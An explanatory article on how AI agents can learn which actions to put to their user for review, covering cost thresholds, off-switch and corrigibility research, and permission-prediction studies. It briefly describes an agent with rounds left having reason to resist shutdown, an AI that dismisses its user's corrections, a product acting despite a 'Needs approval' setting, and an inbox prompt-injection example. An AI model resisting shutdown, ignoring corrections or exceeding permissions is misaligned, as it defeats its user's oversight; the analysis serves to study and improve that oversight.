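# Training AI agents to predict which actions their user would want to review first

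## What it means for an agent to choose what its user reviews

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as sending an email, editing a file, running code or making a purchase. A busy agent takes far more actions in a day than its user could read, and only some of them matter much to the user. The few that the user reviews before they happen therefore have to be selected. A developer can do this in advance by listing risky actions, or a system can learn to do it by using the user's past answers to predict which new actions they would want to review first.

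Older software faced a milder form of this problem. A phone app asks for access to the user's location or contacts either at installation or when it first needs them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither arrangement suits agents. Asking at installation requires the developer to know in advance what the app will use, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. Asking at the moment of use is tolerable when an app needs only a few resources, but an agent may need many pieces of the user's data for a single request, so the user would face many prompts.

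### A running example and its terms

An assistant with access to one person's email, files and code might propose 200 actions in a working day. Most are small, such as archiving newsletters, renaming files, drafting replies and running tests. A few have larger consequences, like sending a contract to a client or deleting a folder. The person has other work to do and will look at only about ten of the 200, so the assistant has to choose which ten to show.

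The person in this example is the user, or formally the principal, meaning the party on whose behalf the agent acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user more broadly as whoever issues the initial request, which lets one agent be the user of another, but here the user is human.

A proposed action is usually a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. For example, a call might remove a file at a given path by moving it to the trash. Because the call is explicit, other software can hold it before it runs. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy between the agent and its tools that forwards each call, blocks it or puts it to the user. To escalate is to stop before an action and ask the user to decide. The asking policy is the rule, written or learned,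 that determines whether the agent acts, escalates or refuses for each proposed action.

The policy needs both the action and its context, which includes the user's instruction, what the agent has read and done so far, and what the action would affect. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measures the effect of context using pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature. In one pair, the agent proposes the same calendar edit both times, but the user has asked it either to move a meeting to 3 PM or only to review the calendar for conflicts. When the instruction no longer covered the action, all ten models' willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Three human annotators treated the limits of the instruction more as a matter of judgement, and their votes for acting fell less, from 81% to 53%.

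### Four responses to a proposed action

Pochampally separates four things an agent can do with an action it is considering. For the assistant in the running example they might look like this:

- Act. The user asked for the newsletters to go into the archive, and the assistant archives them.
- Ask permission. The assistant could delete the old project folder and knows exactly how, but the user should approve first.
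- Ask for a missing fact. The user wants the final report sent to a client, and the folder holds two files with that name.
- Refuse. A message in the inbox contains hidden instructions to forward the user's passwords. Nobody's approval is wanting here; the assistant should simply not do it.

An agent may ask its user a question because it lacks a fact or because it lacks permission, and people easily confuse the two. If a fact is missing, the agent cannot carry out the task properly, but it may be able to find the answer elsewhere, for instance by checking the dates on the two files. An agent that lacks permission already has every fact it needs, and only the user can give it the authority to proceed.

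Models also respond differently to a user's answer depending on which of the two kinds of question they asked. Pochampally had eight models work with simulated tools and replied with a plain yes whenever a model stopped to ask. The models went ahead in 117 of 120 cases after a simple permission question, in 75% of cases after a question that mixed permission with a request for information, and in 33% after a question about timing. A yes is enough to approve deleting a folder, but it doesn't specify which of two reports to send. A system meant to learn from a user's answers therefore has to keep the two kinds of question apart, or its approval record (the stored list of questions and answers) will mix yeses that mean different things.

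Agents usually stop for reasons other than asking permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping. Requests for approval or confirmation made up 11% of stops, compared with 35% for offering a choice between approaches, 13% for clarifying a vague request, and 12% for missing credentials or access. An assistant that handles email would presumably have more reason to ask for approval.

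### Review before and review afterwards

A user can also review an action after it has happened. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes both arrangements as common in deployed systems, along with a compromise in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible step or low confidence, stops it. Feng and colleagues make the same distinction by the user's role: an approver signs off on consequential actions before they take effect, while an observer reads activity logs and can intervene only with an emergency off-switch.

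With experience, users seem to shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in while it works. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

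Reviewing an action afterwards works if the user can undo it, which is true of renaming a file but not of emailing a client. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible, which would mean one or two of the assistant's 200 actions a day. That rate is probably too low for this assistant, because almost half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, and the study's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. A user may also want to check a reversible change to a shared document before colleagues see it. Still, most of the 200 actions could probably wait safely for a log or a notice with an undo button, which leaves the ten looks for actions where seeing them first makes a difference.

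### Three kinds of asking policy

The simplest way for an agent to decide when to ask its user is to follow fixed rules for each type of action. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), every action has a label that the developers chose in advance. The user must approve every file upload because uploads are labeled as always irreversible, but the agent can scroll a page without approval because scrolling is labeled as never irreversible. Fixed rules are predictable, and a user can read them, but they are coarse. A rule about sending email treats a note to a spouse the same as an announcement to four hundred customers.

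Users can write such rules themselves, which makes the rules more personal but no more fine-grained. Yan had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. One group first set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but users still had to make most of the decisions that the rules were meant to settle, one by one. If an agent took 200 actions a day and its user could review only ten, a rule of "ask before sending" could use up all ten reviews by mid-morning.

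A second kind of policy uses a general model to judge, from the proposed action and its context, whether a person should see it. *Magentic-UI* does this for actions whose label is uncertain, such as clicking a button. Commercial products tend to apply fixed rules before using the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic uses a fixed list to allow file reads, searches and other steps that change nothing, without running a classifier on them. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that its classifier reviews only a small share of actions, because lists of allowed commands and a sandbox (an enclosed environment that limits what a command can affect) cover many of the rest.

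Pochampally found that three general models applied written rules about when to ask with 97% to 100% accuracy, averaged over the cases for acting and the cases for asking. Without written rules, the ten models tested matched the annotators' majority choice among four responses in only 51% to 73% of scenarios. The annotators also disagreed with one another. When two of them agreed, the third chose the same response in 74% to 80% of cases. So the models can follow a rule they are given, but they lack one for ambiguous cases, partly because different people would write different rules.

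Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that better models will not solve this problem, because some decisions depend on facts about the user that appear nowhere in the request, such as a boundary the user never mentioned. A more capable model has no more access to those facts than a weaker one. Michael and Roesner (2026) give an example in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. A product might let passport details go only to recognised airlines, but that rule is wrong for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and for someone who never wants the details shared.

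The third kind of policy learns from this user's own answers. Wu and colleagues built one for a narrower question, whether an agent may share a given piece of the user's data, using the decisions of 205 participants in imagined scenarios. Their predictor combined a language model that saw the user's earlier decisions with a method that used the decisions of similar users. With no history for the user, it was right 66.9% of the time. History from one to four earlier requests improved that by 10.8%, and the full system reached 85.1%. Imagined choices about data differ from real decisions about sending and deleting, so the figures do not carry over directly to the assistant, but they do show that a short record of a user's decisions can help predict later ones.

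The second and third kinds can use the same language model, but they differ in the evidence the model has. Only a policy with access to a user's answers can pick up preferences that the user never wrote down and might not think to mention. For example, the user may allow any change to test code but stop every message to the landlord or, since March, may no longer care about small refunds. The policy can learn these preferences only where it has asked or where the user has objected unprompted.

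### Missed and needless escalations

An asking policy can go wrong in two ways. A missed escalation is an action that the agent took without asking and that the user would have wanted to review. A needless escalation is an action put to a user who did not want to be asked. Suppose that on one day the user would have wanted to see 12 of the assistant's 200 actions, and that the policy selected ten:

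| | User wanted to review it | User did not want to be asked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put to the user first | 7 | 3 (needless) | 10 |
| Done without asking | 5 (missed) | 185 | 190 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

Precision is the share of questions that were worth asking, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. Recall is the share of the actions the user cared about that reached them, here 7 out of 12, or 58%. Ten actions picked at random would on average have included less than one of the 12, so this policy does much better than chance. With only ten questions and 12 actions worth seeing, recall cannot rise above 83%.

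Accuracy is a poor guide here. The policy in the table made the right choice for 192 of the 200 actions, or 96%, but a policy that never asked anything would score 94% and miss all 12 actions it should have asked about. Even a low rate of needless questions can be a problem, because asking about just 5% of the 188 routine actions would use nine questions, nearly the whole day's allowance.

Policies differ in which error they tend to make. In the scenarios of Pochampally, which lean towards borderline cases, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the cases where the annotators would have held back, and held back in 19% of those where they would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20% and 29%. Which model is preferable depends on how bad a missed action is compared with an interruption.

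Many policies give each action a probability, such as the chance that the user would object to it, and select the actions with the highest probabilities for review. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match what happens. For example, a policy that gives forty actions a 10% chance of objection is calibrated at that level if the user, shown all forty, would object to about four. Calibration alone does not make a policy useful. A model that gave all 200 actions the same probability, equal to the overall rate of objections, would be well calibrated but would not help in picking ten.

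### How products let users answer

Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause for the user's approval at some point. The simplest interface lets the user allow or deny an action. The most common addition is memory, usually an "always allow" button that stops the product from asking about the same action again, either for the session or permanently. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user edit an action's details before approving it. The coding agent Devin accepts comments and asks for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Cursor's administrator settings can allow an action, warn about it, require a further check, or deny it. Several products also have a mode that runs everything without asking. According to Anthropic's documentation *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions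 in a mode where a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, although a user's explicit "ask" rules still produce a prompt.

These controls do not always work as labeled. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had set that permission to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action under a permission and offered no way to grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, did not let them set any permissions. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder after granting it.

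The form of the user's answer also limits what a system can learn from it. An edit shows what was wrong with the action, while a denial shows only that something was wrong. An approval without comment does not show whether the user was glad to be asked, so the three needless escalations in the table may look the same in the record as the questions that were worth asking.

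## When an interruption is worth its cost

Asking the user always takes some of their time, but it prevents a loss only if they did not want the action. The agent therefore has to weigh a small, certain loss of time against a larger, uncertain loss from an unwanted action.

### The cost threshold

Let c be the time one review takes and L the loss from one unwanted action, both in minutes of the user's time, and let p be the chance that the user would object to the action. If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, and the user catches every unwanted action, the loss is c whether or not the user approves. Asking has the lower expected loss when p × L is greater than c, or when p is greater than c/L.

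Suppose a review takes one minute and clearing up after a wrong email takes 20. The assistant should then ask for a review when the chance that the user would object is above 1/20, or 5%. At a 10% chance, the expected loss is two minutes, which justifies a one-minute review. At a 2% chance, the expected loss is 24 seconds, so the assistant should send the email without asking.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the same rule in terms of the agent's chance of being right. The agent should escalate when that chance falls below 1 − c/L, which is the best threshold if the agent's probabilities are accurate. The paper also tests eight language models without mentioning any costs to them. It tells each model how accurate a prediction is likely to be and estimates the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. That accuracy was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for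 GPT-5-nano. By the formula, the first model acts as if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and the second as if it cost 11 times as much. A developer who leaves the decision to the model accepts the model's ratio without choosing it.

The threshold is useful only if p differs from action to action. Suppose four of the assistant's 200 daily actions are unwanted, and each loses the user 20 minutes. At a minute per review, reviewing everything would take 200 minutes, while reviewing nothing would lose 80. A predictor that picks ten actions, including three of the four unwanted ones, reduces the total to 30 minutes: ten for the reviews and 20 for the unwanted action it missed. Without such a predictor, every action has the same expected harm, and it is usually best to review all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an exception. If unreviewed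 mistakes affect later actions, the harm per action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews, so some review is worthwhile even when the average harm is smaller than the burden of a review. In its example, where that harm is a third of the burden, the best policy reviews about a fifth of actions.

The cost c also has several parts. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models questions about missing facts and counts separately the interruption from a notification, the time the person spends answering, and the delay to the task. The delay can outweigh the other two. If a client expects a contract by noon and the user is in a meeting until three, waiting for a one-minute review makes the contract at least three hours late. Delay matters less if the agent can work on other parts of the task while it waits, and in the model such an agent can do better by asking earlier.

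### When the reviewer may miss the problem

The rule so far assumes that the user notices every unwanted action they review. Let d be the chance that they notice. Asking then costs c and still leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L from problems that slip through. Compared with acting alone, the review saves p × d × L, which is the action's review value. Asking is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c, so the threshold rises from c/L to c/(d × L). With a one-minute review, the thresholds are:

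| Loss from an unwanted action | User always notices | User notices half the time | User notices one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (a misnamed file) | 50% | never ask | never ask |
| 20 minutes (a wrong email) | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 200 minutes (a lost folder) | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |

Users often have little chance of noticing a problem, because approval prompts tend to show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of the 290 reports it analysed to uninformative prompts. One prompt was for approval to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run. Users who see many prompts like this may also stop reading them, which lowers d further.

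A weak reviewer raises the threshold for asking without making any action safer. If the user cannot judge a deletion command, the assistant could list the files that would disappear, which raises d, move them to the trash, which lowers L, or leave the folder alone. The formula compares asking only with acting, so a result of "not worth asking" does not mean the assistant should go ahead.

Reviewers also stop some good actions. If the user wrongly stops a share f of good actions, each worth B minutes, asking loses an expected (1 − p) × f × B additional minutes. With f at 5% and B at 10 minutes, the threshold for the email rises from 5% to about 7%, even for a user who notices every problem.

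### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to software in which either the person or the program can take the initiative. Its example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment.

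Horvitz gave each combination of response and user's wish a value between zero and one. The following values are made up for illustration:

| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If the user wants the action with probability w, then acting is worth w on average, asking is worth 0.9, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8w. Doing nothing is best when w is below 12.5%, asking is best between 12.5% and 90%, and acting is best above 90%. At the upper threshold, the chance of objection is 10%, which is again c/L, since asking loses c = 0.1 and an unwanted action loses L = 1. Below the lower threshold, the action is so unlikely to be welcome that even asking would waste the user's time.

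Both thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so the program should be more certain before it acts. A failure to help is worse for someone in a hurry, so the program should act at a lower probability. LookOut users could set the values or the thresholds themselves.

LookOut's mistakes mostly opened a calendar that nobody needed, but an agent's mistakes range from trivial to very serious. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) shows that a single fixed threshold on the probability of need may not be optimal when actions also differ in risk. It also argues against treating permission as one more cost, because a large enough benefit could then outweigh a missing authorization. In its framework, an agent can't take an action that needs permission until the user has verifiably given it, however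 confident the agent is that the user would agree. The threshold then applies only to actions that the user has already authorized the agent to take alone.

### Four things a system might predict

The chance of objection can mean several things. A system might predict that the user would deny the action if asked, that they would regret it later, that a review would change the outcome, or that they simply wish to be consulted. These often coincide, but each pair comes apart on some action the assistant might take:

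| Proposed action | True | Not true |
|---|---|---|
| Move a client meeting to Friday, when nobody yet knows that the client leaves on Thursday | The user would regret it | The user would deny it |
| Send a contract with last year's price, which the user would correct and then approve | Review would change the outcome | The user would deny it |
| Send a condolence note that the user would approve word for word | The user wishes to be consulted | The user would deny it |
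| Delete a folder called "old drafts" that holds the only copy of a lease, which the user would approve from the name | The user would regret it | Review would change the outcome |
| Unsubscribe from a newsletter that the user misses slightly a month later | The user would regret it | The user wishes to be consulted |
| Send a routine reminder whose wording the user would tidy if they saw it | Review would change the outcome | The user wishes to be consulted |

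Past answers to permission questions can train an assistant to predict which actions a user will deny, but only for the kinds of action it has asked about. Users show regret later, when they undo an edit, send a correction or rate a day's actions a week afterwards. This evidence can cover actions the assistant took without asking, but many regrets are never recorded. To learn whether review changes outcomes, a developer has to store each action as first proposed and compare it with what happened after the user reviewed it.

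Approving an action doesn't show that the user wanted to be asked about it. Better evidence comes from standing rules, clicks on "always allow", and occasionally asking users whether they wanted to be consulted. Outside raters can also judge this. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares how well agents repair damage, and its rating form has a separate criterion for respecting the user's choice and consulting them where appropriate. Tang and colleagues point out that a question has no value as information if its answer would change nothing, but that asking it can still be polite or help the relationship. Asking about the condolence note is an example.

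The cost rule depends mainly on whether review would change the outcome, and by how much. Denials are a convenient substitute for that measure, but they also depend on which bad actions the user notices. If the user notices only half of the bad actions and never stops a good one, they will deny half as many actions as they should. A model trained on those denials therefore predicts p × d rather than p. Its output should be compared with c/L, because dividing that threshold by d as well would count the user's inattention twice. The model would also never learn to flag the deletion of the folder with the lease, since the user approves such deletions.

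### Asking as rarely as possible

Few users could say how many minutes they lose to a wrong email. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) avoid that question by having the developer set a limit on missed help. Their agent can finish a task alone or first seek support from a person or a tool. For each case, they compare the agent's output with and without support and record whether support made it materially better. They define the value of support as the probability of such an improvement, given what the agent knows and what it would do alone.

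They limit the missed-support error, which is the share of cases missed among those where support would have helped. If the 12 actions that the user wanted to see in the earlier table are also the ones that review would have improved, this error is 42%, because the policy's recall is 58%. Like recall, it does not look better just because most actions are routine.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the policy that asks least often while keeping this error under the limit asks whenever the value of support exceeds a single threshold. It may have to choose at random whether to ask in cases exactly at the threshold. This is because every question adds equally to the total, but its expected contribution to catching the cases that matter is proportional to the value of support. Asking first in the cases with the highest values therefore meets the limit with the fewest questions.

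For example, suppose review would improve each of ten actions with probability 60%, each of another 30 with probability 10%, and one of the remaining 160. The expected number of improvable actions is 6 + 3 + 1, or ten. If the assistant asks about only the first group, it catches six of these on average, which is enough if it may miss up to 40% of improvable actions. If it may miss only 10%, it must ask about the second group too, for 40 questions in all. The limit and the mix of actions determine the threshold, so no one has to estimate L.

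The value of support plays the same role as p × d, because it depends on both whether the agent is wrong and whether the reviewer can help. An agent may be very unsure about a command and still have little reason to show it to a user who can't read it. Developers have to estimate this value from experience, and Kiyani and colleagues provide an algorithm that does this while the agent works.

Whether an interruption is worthwhile depends largely on what counts as a material improvement. For tasks with a checkable answer, Kiyani and colleagues counted support as helpful only if the agent alone was wrong and the supported answer was right. They suggest that when support is reliable, any change in the output can serve as a rough sign of improvement. But by that measure, tidying a reminder would count as much as correcting the price in a contract. Their theorem also assumes that all improvements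 are equally important and all questions equally burdensome, and they leave finer versions to future work. A developer whose assistant handles both reminders and contracts would need either a strict definition of "material" or separate limits for different kinds of action.

### The off-switch game

Under the rules so far, a designer decides when the agent should ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent trying to serve a person can have its own reason to ask. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the person. The robot can act, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. For an assistant, being switched off is equivalent to having a proposal turned down.

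*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a worked example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. By its estimate, the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the user accepts if the value is positive and declines otherwise. The value is positive 60% of the time and then averages 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking. This gain is again p × L, the 40% chance that the user objects times the average loss of 20 that declining avoids.

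If the assistant is more confident and expects a value between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the gain from asking shrinks to 0.5. The assistant should still ask, because the game has no penalty for questions. If each question carried a penalty of 1, the assistant would ask in the first case and book in the second.

The gain also depends on the user's reliability. Suppose that the answer is wrong some of the time, so that the user blocks some good bookings and lets some bad ones through. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the gain disappears at these rates:

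| Possible value of the booking | Book at once | Ask a reliable user | Gain from asking | Error rate that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking never makes the expected result worse if the person always chooses correctly, and that it improves the result if the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. They also analyse a person who makes mistakes, mostly on unimportant choices. Asking then becomes less worthwhile as the robot grows more certain or the person less reliable. In their extreme example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

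A designer could make an agent ask more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but the agent would then choose worse actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. An assistant that learns from its user's answers should become more certain over time and ask less, which is desirable only if the certainty is justified.

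### Where the case for deferring fails

The result depends on several assumptions that do not hold for a working assistant, including that questions don't burden the user. Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks for approval before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate. It would probably never do anything unwanted, but would be too annoying to use. When questions do burden the user, the best agent sometimes acts while still unsure.

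Freedman and Gleave also relax the assumption that the game lasts only one round. An agent with 99 rounds left may have a better action to suggest, so it has a reason to stay on even after the person tells it to shut down. They fix this by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the current action without ending the game. Denying an action in an ordinary approval prompt already works in much the same way.

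The person in the original game also knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption in an example about deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

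| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to answer without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so the user agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. Asking even a perfectly rational user can therefore lower the payoff if the question leaves out what the assistant knows. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can safely leave the decision to the user. Garber and colleagues found that more limited communication does not always help, and in some cases makes the best assistant defer less.

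The agent's own reasoning can fail too. Neth notes that the proof requires an agent that maximizes expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. He adds that an agent especially averse to bad outcomes may prefer not to learn more. It is not clear that language-model agents reason this way. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps, and bases the incentive to ask on learned rewards instead of built-in uncertainty about the person's preferences.

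A mistaken belief about the user may be the most serious problem, because the agent can then misread the answers that should correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises this concern about agents with errors in their code. Gleave gives the example of an AI that is convinced its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI concludes that they are wrong about their own tastes and still believes they love vanilla.

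## Learning a user's wishes from past approvals

To apply the cost rule, the assistant must estimate how likely the user is to object to each action. The most direct evidence is the user's own past answers, which the assistant keeps in its approval record. It must then judge which earlier actions resemble the new one and how well the answers to those predict the user's response this time.

### From an action to a row of features

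Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, describes an action by its tool, its arguments and the resource it targets, such as a file or a database. The context consists of the state of the project, the description of the task and the history of the session. The answer is simply approve or deny. A few rows of the assistant's record might look like this:

| Tool | Target | Audience | Can the user undo it? | Task | Answer |
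|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Contract | One client | No | "Get the contract out today" | Approved |
| Send email | Price change | 400 customers | No | "Draft the announcement" | Denied |
| Delete | Folder "old drafts" | Nobody else | For 30 days | "Tidy the project folder" | Approved |
| Edit | Shared budget | Six colleagues | Yes | "Update the March figures" | Approved |

The tool and target come straight from the tool call. The other columns take some work. A developer can label each tool as reversible or not, and software can count an email's recipients. These derived features matter because the first two rows use the same tool, so a system trained only on tool names would learn that this user approves half of all emails. If it is also given the audience and the task, it can learn that the user objected to a mass mailing when they had asked only for a draft.

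### Predicting phone permissions

Researchers first tried to predict permission decisions on smartphones. In *Follow My Recommendations*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) tested an assistant that recommended permission settings. Their poster, *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions*, explains that the assistant used a person's answers to assign them to a profile of like-minded users and took its recommendations from that profile. In a field study, 72 people using their own phones adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. Despite daily reminders to review their settings, they later changed only 5.1% of those they had adopted.

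A setting applies to every later use of a permission, whatever the circumstances. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tried to predict decisions about single requests instead. They modified the Android software on 131 people's phones to ask them, about once a day, whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. Participants answered 4,224 of these questions and said no to 60%.

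By then, Android had begun asking once for each combination of app and permission and reusing the answer. In a replay of the participants' answers, this method agreed with their later answers about 84% of the time. Just over half of the participants allowed almost everything or refused almost everything, and for them the first answer was right 93% of the time. For the rest, whose answers varied with circumstances such as whether the app was visible on the screen, the first answer was right only 64% of the time.

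Wijesekera and colleagues trained a classifier on whether the app was visible, the type of permission, the time of day, and how often the person had refused in similar circumstances. Adding the past refusals raised its accuracy from about 84% to 92%. With 12 well-chosen questions per person, median accuracy reached 96.8%, but more than half of the participants were consistent and easy to predict. For participants whose decisions depended on the circumstances, the classifier was about 80% accurate, making 43% fewer errors than reusing their first answer.

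The study favoured frequent requests, because those would cause the most interruptions. More than half of its questions were about apps looking up nearby Wi-Fi networks. An agent's most consequential actions are rare, so a record collected this way would contain few examples of them.

### Predicting what an agent may share

A phone has a short, fixed list of permissions, but an agent's tools can request almost any kind of data. The study by Wu and colleagues covered 142 types of data and 21 tools. Each participant answered 20 permission questions, such as whether to give a tax tool their Social Security number. They could choose "always share", "share, but ask me next time", "don't share, but ask me next time" or "never share".

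The researchers tested their predictor's two sources of evidence separately and together. They gave the language model the request, the tool and the type of data for each earlier decision, along with some facts about the participant's background and attitudes. They drew on evidence from similar users through collaborative filtering, a method common in film and shopping recommendations. This method can't make predictions about a type of data that nobody has answered a question about. To combine the two sources, the researchers added the filter's most confident predictions to the language model's prompt as extra examples.

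| Evidence | Accuracy on all requests | Refusals wrongly predicted as permission | Accuracy when confident | Requests predicted with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 83.3% | 16.7% | 95.8% | 27.3% |
| The user's own history | 84.4% | 17.9% | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Both | 85.1% | 15.2% | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Combining the two helped only slightly. The overall accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because participants had allowed 69% of the requests in the test data. A predictor that approved every request would have been slightly more accurate than the model without any history (66.9%).

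The false-permission rate, in the third column, shows the value of history more clearly. It was 30.6% without history, 25.4% with history from one to four earlier queries, and 15.2% with the full history of four to 16 queries. Even then, the system would have shared about one in seven of the items that the user wanted to withhold. Acting only on confident predictions reduces such errors, but it leaves 74% of requests to the user. If the same share applied to the assistant's 200 daily actions, the assistant would have to ask about 148 of them.

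Accuracy also varied widely across types of data and users. The system predicted decisions about hobbies and fitness goals perfectly but was right only 59% of the time about payment details, where participants disagreed much more. It made no errors for 13% of users. For one user, who shared freely with health and travel tools but often refused finance and shopping tools, it was right 49% of the time.

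### The answers left out of the test

Wu and colleagues counted only "always share" and "never share" as true preferences. On average, participants gave those two answers to 44.5% of requests for data that the task needed, so the test left out more than half of the answers. It left out more where the data was sensitive, about 61% in finance compared with 42% in entertainment. The researchers also excluded people who had given "always" or "never" answers in fewer than five scenarios, which removed some of those most inclined to decide case by case.

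The 85.1% therefore measures how well the system predicts settled preferences. The missing answers may be the most useful for learning when to ask, because a user who answers "share, but ask me next time" is directly asking to be consulted. A predictor trained on all four answers could learn when to act, when to ask and when to refuse. Wu and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could try this.

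Wijesekera and colleagues had raised a similar objection to earlier work on phones. One study had discarded cases in which a person first denied an app a permission and later allowed it. Wijesekera and colleagues argued that such conflicts are common and reflect real preferences, so a model has to account for them.

Even a user's firm answer can be based on a mistake. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the agent asked for some data the task did not need in a quarter of its permission questions. Participants shared such data 78.2% of the time when they accepted the agent's presentation of it as necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary. When they accepted it as necessary, 30% of their answers were "always share", which a learning system would store as a lasting permission.

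### Written preferences and past choices

Users can also write down what they want. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected short privacy statements from 307 people, along with 14,682 of their decisions about phone permissions. On average, GPT-4o's decisions matched 66.5% of a person's decisions without a statement and 70.4% with one. The effect varied widely, with agreement rising by as much as 55 percentage points for some people and falling by as much as 33 for others. Some of the people with the largest falls had written a very permissive statement but refused most requests, or had written a very restrictive one but allowed most.

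*DRACULA* (2026) compares users' past selections with written rules as evidence of what they want from research agents. A user's past selections substantially improved predictions of which actions they would want. Rules that users wrote, or that a GPT model inferred from their selections, did no better than the selections themselves.

A few past decisions may not be enough, though. When Groschupp and colleagues added eight of a person's decisions to the statement, agreement fell by about one point. The model wrongly allowed fewer requests but wrongly denied more. Participants in Wu and colleagues' test had each supplied about 42 usable decisions, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the contrast to the number of decisions alone.

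### When one approval covers another request

A language model given a list of past decisions has to work out which of them apply to a new request. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, replaced part of this step with a fixed rule. Their system, ARIEL, stores each request as five fields: the type of data, whose data it is, who sends it, who receives it, and the purpose or condition. It then looks for earlier requests that differ from the new one in at most one field.

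A language model ranks the two values of that field, for instance by how sensitive the data is. If the user let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account, the approval also covers giving the bank part of the number for the same purpose. Refusing to give part of the number implies refusing to give all of it. By the same logic, permission to send a draft to a whole project team would let the assistant send it to one trusted member of the team, but not to a client. If several earlier requests apply, ARIEL follows the majority. If none applies or the vote is tied, it asks the user.

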